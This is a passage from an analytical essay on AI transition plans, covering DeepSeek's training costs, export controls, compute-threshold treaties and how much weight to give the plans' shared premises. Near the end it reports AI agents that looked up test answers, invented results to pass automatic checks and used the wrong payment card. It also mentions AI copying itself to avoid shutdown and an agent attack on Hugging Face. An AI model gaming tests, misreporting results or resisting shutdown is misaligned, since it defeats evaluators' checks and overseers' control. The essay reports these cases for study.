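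Official talks are beginning to produce better evidence. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019. The Chinese and US governments held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and Xi and President Trump agreed to resume government talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University commented that the meeting mattered for establishing shared bottom lines and continuing the dialogue, not for any immediate breakthrough.

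In September 2026, after another summit, Axios reported that China and the United States had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The United States also announced a channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the other term. The different names suggest that Beijing was willing to discuss superintelligence before it had publicly adopted the premise.

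## DeepSeek as a test of the claim that compute is concentrated

Most of the premises in the transition plans will remain untested until AI is far more capable than it is now. The compute claim is a partial exception, because in the winter of 2024–25 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models that many commentators took as proof that it was wrong. The claim has four parts, which can fail separately:

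- Training a frontier model needs vast compute.
- Few actors hold that much compute.
- Developers who are behind catch up slowly.
- Large AI projects are too big to hide.

Export controls depend most on slow catching up, whereas a treaty with inspections depends most on large projects being visible.

### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason at length before answering. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

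*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality than DeepSeek-V3, took 30.84 million chip-hours to train on better chips. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers contrast their 2,048 chips with rivals' clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands.

The $5.6 million covers only the official training run. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also excludes salaries, data and buildings. Estimates for V3 that count more of these costs run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Unconfirmed press reports put DeepSeek's total stock at 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion.

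DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 until September 2025, when a peer-reviewed version of its paper appeared in *Nature*. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reports that the training used 512 H800s. At $2 an hour per chip, $294,000 would rent those chips for 12 days. That figure covers only the reasoning stage, which DeepSeek added to a finished V3. Including V3, R1 cost about $6 million on the same narrow accounting.

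### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from using only part of the model at a time. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The parameters are grouped into "experts", and a small routing calculation picks a few experts for each token.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active for each, so the total was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. With all 671 billion parameters active, training would have taken 18 times as many. But a fully active model of that size would also have been better, so the real saving was less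 than 18-fold.

DeepSeek also compressed V3's attention memory, the records of earlier tokens that a language model looks back at while it writes. V3 expands these records when needed. The compression mainly makes the model cheaper to run on long texts. For much of its arithmetic, DeepSeek used numbers stored in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which halves the memory they occupy and roughly doubles how many a chip can process each second.

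Finally, DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. This was particularly useful on the H800, because Nvidia had slowed the connections between those chips to comply with the first US export rules. Other companies had already used most of these methods, and the University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) concludes that no single breakthrough explains the result.

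### Three readings in early 2025

Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025 (Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). Some analysts concluded that the premise behind American policy had failed. *DeepSeek's Disruption*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that cutting-edge AI no longer depended exclusively on massive computing resources. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited hardware more efficiently.

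Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so matching the American models of a year earlier should have cost a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by the equivalent of about a factor of two in training cost, so an eightfold saving would have been "on trend". He put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, which is consistent with eight times V3's $5.6 million, or about $45 million.

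Amodei's figures fit the trend partly because he chose them. The fourfold rate was a guess, and he didn't give an exact cost for Sonnet. His team's published estimate from 2020 was 1.68-fold a year, though it left out improvements in hardware and engineering. At that rate V3 should have cost only 3.4 times less, and DeepSeek would have been well ahead of the trend. He also ran a competitor of DeepSeek and had called for tighter export controls a few weeks earlier.

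Amodei's more important point was that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the same money on a better model, because a better model is worth so much. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips, however much DeepSeek had saved on V3.

Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, argued that it was too early to judge the export controls. The October 2022 rules still allowed H800 sales to China, and the US banned them only a year later, so DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips it could buy legally. China was still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips bought before the restrictions, and the controls would hurt when those centres needed replacing. They also distinguished two results of better algorithms. An "access effect" lets smaller companies match what others have already achieved, and a "performance effect" lets companies with the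 largest clusters go further than before.

Lennart Heim had co-written the 2024 paper on governing AI through computing power, so both defences of the compute claim came from people who already held it. Their best evidence came from an outsider, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng. He had estimated that DeepSeek needed twice the compute to get the same results, and twice as much again because its data was less efficient, so four times as much in all. He said the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Liang had a commercial reason to complain about the embargo, but he had no stake in American theories of AI governance.

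### What happened next

If the controls take time to work, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as American companies built larger clusters. Amodei predicted that the gap in chips would "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centres.

DeepSeek's next major model was larger, as Amodei's argument about spending implies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a preview model with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took about 10^25 operations, three times as many as V3's. DeepSeek took roughly a year and a half to triple its training compute, whereas Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a chip shortage would produce slower growth like this.

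DeepSeek tested one part of V4's software, which spreads the model's experts across many chips, on both Nvidia hardware and Huawei's Ascend chips. It reports speedups for running the model and for generating practice answers during training. This is good evidence that Chinese chips can help run V4, but not that DeepSeek trained V4 on them.

DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the best American models by about three to six months in reasoning. Most outside estimates are similar, although they usually compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for the period since January 2026. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, had matched GPT-5.4 after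 3.4 months.

Public benchmarks may make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into seven or eight. The private tests may exaggerate the gap slightly, since testers often run Chinese models through outside providers whose versions sometimes have faults.

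The lag in practical work may have shrunk more than the scores show. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

So far the controls have not widened the gap between American and Chinese models as Heim and Amodei would lead one to expect. The rise from three months to four is small, and it could come from a change in which models Epoch compared. But American companies keep some of their best systems private, so the gap between public Chinese models and unreleased American ones is larger than these measurements show. Heim and Huang also expected the controls to limit how many people Chinese companies could serve, which benchmarks don't measure.

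### How fast algorithms improve

How long a follower takes to catch up depends on how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. If it falls by a factor E each year, a follower with 1/c of the leader's compute reaches the leader's level after

ln c / ln E years

Estimates of E differ widely. The table applies the formula to two followers, one with Liang's fourfold handicap and one with the 1.5% of the world's chips that Plan A expects inspectors to miss. The second is trying to match what somebody else did with the remaining 98.5%.

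| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay with a quarter of the compute | Delay with 1.5% of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's team, 2020, algorithms only | 1.68-fold | 2 years 8 months | 8 years |
| Epoch, algorithms | About 3-fold | 15 months | 3 years 10 months |
| Amodei's guess, 2025 | 4-fold | 12 months | 3 years |
| MIRI researchers, low | 16-fold | 6 months | 18 months |
| MIRI researchers, high | 60-fold | 4 months | 12 months |

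Epoch's estimate mainly measures how quickly the whole field finds better ways to train, while MIRI's researchers estimated how much less compute a later developer needs to reach a level that another developer has already reached. The later developer knows that the level is possible, and can read published methods and use newer data. It can also train on the answers of the earlier developer's model, a technique called distillation, and so gain part of what the earlier developer's compute produced.

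The observed lag fits the higher figures better. If DeepSeek had a fourfold compute handicap, a four-month lag implies that the compute needed falls 64-fold a year, and an eight-month lag implies 8-fold. A threefold rate would have left DeepSeek more than a year behind. This only weakly confirms MIRI's range, because MIRI also relied on benchmark scores of publicly released models. Liang's estimate of his handicap dates from 2024, and nobody outside the company knows what it is now.

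A follower that catches up quickly might not be able to overtake the leader. If much of its speed comes from copying, it would slow down once it had nothing left to copy. Kokotajlo relies on this possibility when he advises the United States to regulate its own companies first. None of the lag estimates can test it, because American companies have been ahead throughout.

### What the later plans assume

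MIRI published its proposed treaty ten months after DeepSeek released R1. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. MIRI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would have banned it.

A fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve. At Epoch's rate, a developer could train a model as good as R1 below the threshold 15 months after R1's release, which would have been April 2026. At the highest of MIRI's own rates, it would have taken four months. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms and research that would make cheating harder to detect. The original claim about compute gives these restrictions the least support, because researchers can pass on a new training method in conversation, which is harder to monitor than chips.

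The treaty would forbid keeping more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3's main training run, which took 54 days. At that rate, 16 similar chips would need three weeks to reach the treaty's threshold for monitoring and almost six years to reach its threshold for a ban. Matching DeepSeek's cluster would require linking 128 clusters of this size.

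The rule is weaker against people who start from a model that already exists. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by September 2025. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run it, and could repeat the original reasoning stage on a copy of V3 in about a year. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies how chips could prove what they are being used for, leaves open how much governments will need to verify beyond the main training run. R1 suggests they might need to verify a great deal, since such a small reasoning stage added so much.

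According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project's Plan A has to finish before better algorithms defeat it. Unlike MIRI's plan, Plan A would leave research legal and require companies to publish it. It would slow algorithmic progress indirectly, by steering companies towards larger training runs in inspected data centres, so that most progress would depend on hardware that a hidden project lacks.

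In one branch of the scenario, such a project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s when the world has about 200 million. Its compute is roughly 250 times that of V3's cluster, enough in principle to repeat V3's training in an afternoon. The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects it to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

The delays in the table's last column are all under a decade. They cover only the time needed to match what others could do when the deal began, and an intelligence explosion may require much more. But at MIRI's rates even a 1,000-fold shortfall would last only 20 to 30 months, so Plan A also needs its steering to slow algorithmic progress greatly. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that it still has "substantial uncertainty".

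DeepSeek may not have caused these precautions. Researchers had measured algorithmic progress for years, and anyone designing a treaty would have had to allow for it. But *A Narrow Path* and *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared before anyone could know whether R1 was a one-off. By the time MIRI and the AI Futures Project wrote their plans, they had seen Chinese companies stay within months of the frontier.

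### A verdict on each part

The frontier still requires vast compute. DeepSeek came close to existing American models but did not surpass them, and it tripled its compute for V4. The companies with the best information are also still buying compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023. That spending overstates what training requires, because some of it pays for serving customers, which Heim and Huang say typically takes 60–80% of an AI company's compute. Matching a level of performance that somebody has already reached has never required vast compute for long.

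Compute also remains concentrated. The United States and China have about 90% of it, according to an Epoch estimate cited in the multinational blueprint. If the reports of its 50,000 chips are right, DeepSeek was never a small company. Huawei's progress would weaken American export controls, because Washington can't tell Huawei what to sell. That progress matters less to Plan A, which already counts Huawei among the few suppliers that the two governments would control together.

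The belief that followers catch up slowly is the one DeepSeek has weakened most. In early 2025 Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and more recent estimates of the lag are mostly shorter. DeepSeek has not refuted the belief, because nobody has yet shown that a follower can stay close without a leader to learn from.

Nobody has tested whether outsiders can detect large projects. DeepSeek published its work and had little reason to hide, and no inspectors went looking. Even so, outsiders don't know how many chips it owns, and US officials suspected it of holding banned H100s. Amodei argued that a country can conceal $1 billion of chips but hardly $10 billion. DeepSeek's chips are reportedly worth about $1 billion, so its case is little evidence about projects ten times larger.

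| Part of the compute claim | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training needs vast compute | Upheld | A new leading model from a company with few chips |
| Few actors hold it | Upheld | Large chip sales outside the United States, China and their allies |
| Followers catch up slowly | Weakened | A lag that grows to a year or more, or a follower that takes the lead |
| Large projects can be seen | Untested | A trial inspection, or the discovery of a large hidden data centre |

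The weakened part of the claim matters most to Amodei's plan, which relies on democracies being far enough ahead to be cautious. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. That would use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead unless Chinese companies waited too, though the lead could be longer if private American models are further ahead than the public ones. MIRI's treaty and Plan A bind both the US and China, so they need less of a lead, but they can't work if governments can't find the chips.

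## Discounting the consensus claim by claim

All nine plans make the speed and control claims at least in part, seven make the compute claim, and six make the two-power claim. If each endorsement were independent and tripled the odds, six endorsements would raise a 20% prior above 99%. Someone who counted plans this way would therefore be almost certain of all four claims, even though the two-power claim has only one origin.

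By the effective-number formula, ten endorsers count as 3.6 independent sources if the correlation ρ is 0.2, 1.8 if it is 0.5 and 1.2 if it is 0.8. A ρ of 0.6 can be read as meaning that 60% of the variance in the authors' errors comes from something they have in common, such as a text or a dataset, and the rest comes from each author separately.

Nobody has measured ρ for the plans, so the ranges below are judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor's *The newsletter at a glance* lists their 2024 essay on how "pseudo-quantification" can make speculation about AI risk look rigorous, and invented values of ρ could do the same. The ranges are useful only for finding which conclusions hold whichever value is right.

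### A range for each claim

The range for the speed claim is 0.5 to 0.8 because every shared channel affects it. The authors have read versions of Good's argument, several have worked at OpenAI, and two of the plans rely on METR's time horizons. The range isn't higher because staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have watched models do research, and because Hinton and Bengio changed their predicted dates after seeing better systems.

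For the control claim, the range for ρ is 0.5 to 0.7. Authors share texts, colleagues and donors, but they depend less on any one dataset. The scientists who changed their minds in 2023 mostly adopted earlier writers' argument that AI would seek power, so ρ is not low. But Wiener reached a similar view independently, and some of the researchers Field surveyed may have too.

The compute claim gets 0.4 to 0.6. One half of it comes from engineering and the other from trade analysis, but most plan authors probably combined them after reading the same policy research, so they could share a mistake in either half. Events after DeepSeek are a reason to doubt that followers catch up slowly, but they don't change how correlated the authors' errors are.

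The two-power claim has the highest range, 0.7 to 0.9, because MIRI and the AI Futures Project adopted a view that American officials and strategists already held. The range stays below 1 because any author could independently check where the leading companies and data centres are.

The last column of the table uses the same 20% prior and the same tripling of the odds.

| Claim | Plans that make it | Main shared channels | ρ (judgement) | Effective number | 20% prior becomes |
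|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 7 | Policy research on chips; Epoch's data; donors | 0.4–0.6 | 2.1–1.5 | 71–57% |
| Control | 9 | Texts; careers; donors | 0.5–0.7 | 1.8–1.4 | 64–53% |
| Speed | 9 | Texts; careers; donors; METR's and Epoch's data; borrowed forecasts | 0.5–0.8 | 1.8–1.2 | 64–49% |
| Two powers | 6 | Washington strategy; donors; the compute claim | 0.7–0.9 | 1.3–1.1 | 52–45% |

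No claim has much more than two independent endorsers at any value in these ranges. One endorsement alone gives 43%, so the other plans together add 2 to 28 percentage points. Counting only the plans that make a claim in full changes each effective number of endorsers by at most 0.15.

The ranking is less certain. Compute and control rank above the two-power claim throughout, though control does so only narrowly. The ranges for compute, control and speed overlap, so the order of those three depends on evidence from outside the plans. Control ranks above speed because it has more outside support, including from the Chinese safety frameworks, while Lu Chuanying and many academics are sceptical about speed.

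Even these figures may give too much weight to the speed and control claims. Their support is unanimous, which can be a sign of copying. Doubters also rarely write transition plans, so the unanimity comes partly from which documents count as plans. To find out whether doubters accept any of the premises, one has to read their own writing.

### What opposed forecasters agreed on

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement. Three of its six authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had written *AI 2027*, and two, Narayanan and Kapoor, had written *AI as Normal Technology*. The sixth, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, brought the others together and wrote the first draft.

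The article grew out of a workshop that CSET hosted in July 2025. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Two months after the workshop, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) still included a section on why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* was hard to find.

Agreement from someone expected to disagree is stronger evidence, because that person would probably not have agreed if the claim were false. Suppose a committed author would say that nobody has solved AI alignment 95% of the time if that were true, and 80% of the time if it were false. His agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.2. A sceptic who would say so 60% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false multiplies them by 6. It would take about ten committed authors,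 each judging separately, to provide as much evidence as this one sceptic. The same applies to people who speak against their own interest, since they are less likely to do so without good reason.

By this standard, the article's most valuable point concerns the control claim. All six authors write that alignment is unsolved for current systems, that AI systems will stay misaligned on the current trajectory, and that evaluations often won't detect it. They want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagree about more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other ways of controlling AI will help manage the effects of deployment, while the *AI 2027* team expects those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. The sceptics therefore support the part of the claim about nobody knowing how to make AI reliably safe, but not the part about losing control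 of superintelligence.

The article gives the speed claim little support. Both sides agree that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived within ten years. They disagree about whether automating AI research would produce it that soon. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will speed up dramatically once AI does all the research, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect a lack of real-world data and feedback to limit it. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In July, Narayanan (2026) repeated in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds unless there is some such discontinuity. The article doesn't discuss the compute and two-power claims.

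Some other points carry almost no weight because hardly anyone would dispute them, such as that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, or that its spread through the economy is generally good. The list is also selective, since the authors set out to record the views they shared.

Kokotajlo no longer holds one of the shared predictions. All the authors expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely", and Kokotajlo's median date was 2030. A year later, he told Patel that an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert was more likely than not before 2029. The shared prediction that AI might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 has held up better, as AI had already overtaken many prominent ones by the spring of 2026.

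The two sides also share more sources than their forecasts suggest. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project from Narayanan and Kapoor's group at Princeton that compares AI agents, received money from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, which also support organisations behind several of the plans. This doesn't mean the money bought agreement, since it paid for measuring what agents can do and the two men have kept their doubts about superintelligence. But a shared donor, a shared workshop and some shared data do lie behind the article.

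Narayanan and Kapoor agree that current AI is not reliably aligned, based partly on their own measurements and partly on the safety literature. The leaderboard team used a language model to search 1,634 records of agents at work and checked a sample of the results by hand. They found agents that looked up a test's answers online, invented plausible results to pass automatic checks, or booked flights with the wrong credit card.

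### Objections to discounting

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Discounting avoids the fallacy as long as it only removes weight that the endorsements had added. If an author's agreement turns out to be no evidence for a claim, the claim's probability should return to what it was before he endorsed it, which is 20% in the examples above. Anyone who lowers it further because MIRI or a billionaire likes the claim commits the fallacy.

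The discount also applies only to claims a reader takes on trust. Someone who has worked through Good's argument and found the missing premise, or has counted the factories that make AI chips, can judge those claims without knowing how many authors agree. Few people can check Anthropic's unpublished evidence on automated research, so the number and independence of the people vouching for it matter more.

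Critics of the plans form correlated groups too. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Many started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. This approach has worked well on ordinary questions, but people who share it will be wrong together if AI breaks the pattern. If ρ were 0.5, the eleven would count as about 1.8 independent sources.

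There is some evidence of such a shared error. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the risks of AI. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that later happened. The experts had also underestimated progress. This is a reason not to treat the superforecasters' agreement as a neutral baseline, though being wrong about benchmarks doesn't make them wrong about extinction.

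Discounting only one side would bias the result. If nine endorsers together count as 1.8 sources, and so do nine equally good critics, the two groups cancel out, and readers are left with their prior and any arguments they can check themselves.

Heavy discounting still leaves a decision-maker with something to act on, because many decisions don't need certainty. A precaution whose downside is a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the claim is more than 10% likely, and the 20% prior already exceeds that. A measure whose downside is nine-tenths of the loss needs a probability above 90%, and none of the discounted figures comes close. Requiring companies to report safety incidents is nearer to the first kind, and bombing another country's data centre is nearer to the second. Some of the sceptics in the FRI project reasoned similarly. One said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance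 of losing most of humanity called for the same policy response.

Policies that both sides accept are another basis for action. The Asterisk article, written by six people, calls for independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. It also calls for governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion, even though two of the six doubt that there will be one.

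### Making agreement more informative

The easiest remedy is for authors to state, for each premise in a plan, whether they measured it, worked it out or took it on trust, and from whom. The Asterisk article does a little of this by disclosing who wrote the first draft, so readers know that one person chose the initial list of points.

Authors seem more willing to admit limitations than to have their claims checked. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on alignment. Nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Navaie coded this small pilot alone, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. He proposes a code of eight principles for such research, including independent verification, with four levels of disclosure meant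 to reconcile openness with security and commercial secrecy. Such a code could suit companies like Anthropic that won't publish their internal data.

Groups could also collect estimates before discussion and publish them alongside the later ones, so that readers could see how far people had moved towards one another, as Lorenz's students did. If plan authors privately gave probabilities for twenty events happening within a year, researchers could calculate how correlated their errors were. This would replace guesses about ρ with a measurement, though an imperfect one, because people who make the same mistakes about next year's benchmarks may not make the same mistakes about superintelligence.

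A funder could commission plans from people outside the field, such as arms-control inspectors, economists or Chinese scholars, and ask them not to read the existing plans until they had submitted their own. Knight and Leveson similarly kept their programmers apart, and the programmers still failed on the same hard inputs. Commissioning plans this way would therefore prevent mistakes copied from existing plans, but not mistakes people make because the question is hard. Newcomers would also make errors that specialists avoid.

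Finding real outsiders takes effort. Field and colleagues used a simple method to reach beyond their friends when recruiting researchers for interviews: they asked early participants to suggest others who might disagree with them. Outside review also has limits. Transformer reports that overworked computer science academics, who review without pay, increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Paying outsiders for careful criticism would probably achieve more than sending plans to conferences.

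Adversarial collaboration takes more work from participants. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, defines it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. FRI tried it on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people, half sceptical about AI risk and half concerned, for eight weeks of reading, forecasting, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They had to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

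Opinions barely changed, with the concerned group's median falling from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rising from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little to do with even the concerned group's drop. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

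The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two groups agreed much more about the longer run. Both thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, and the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, against the concerned group's 40%. They differed mainly over how soon AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

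For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would treat a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of new evidence. Participants might instead follow their group, and the study couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the forecasts within each camp were not independent.

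Open Philanthropy funded the project, and the concerned participants came through Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community. Lifland and Karnofsky commented on the report. The concerned group therefore came from the same network as many of the plans, and the contrast with the sceptics may be sharper than it would be among AI experts in general.

A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), appeared in the journal Risk Analysis. The sceptics said a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory would. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to such a demonstration, although the crux concerned self-copying and avoiding shutdown. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the attack changed their minds.

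Later efforts have focused on questions that experiments can answer soon. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues launched CRUX in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. In this project, 17 researchers with a range of expectations about AI run long, realistic tests. In the first, an agent built a simple app and got it into Apple's App Store with two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. The test cost about $1,000, of which about $25 went to building and submitting the app. Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Cotra, who are not authors, took part in conversations that informed the project. The team also plans to test agents on AI research, whose automation the two sides disagree about most.
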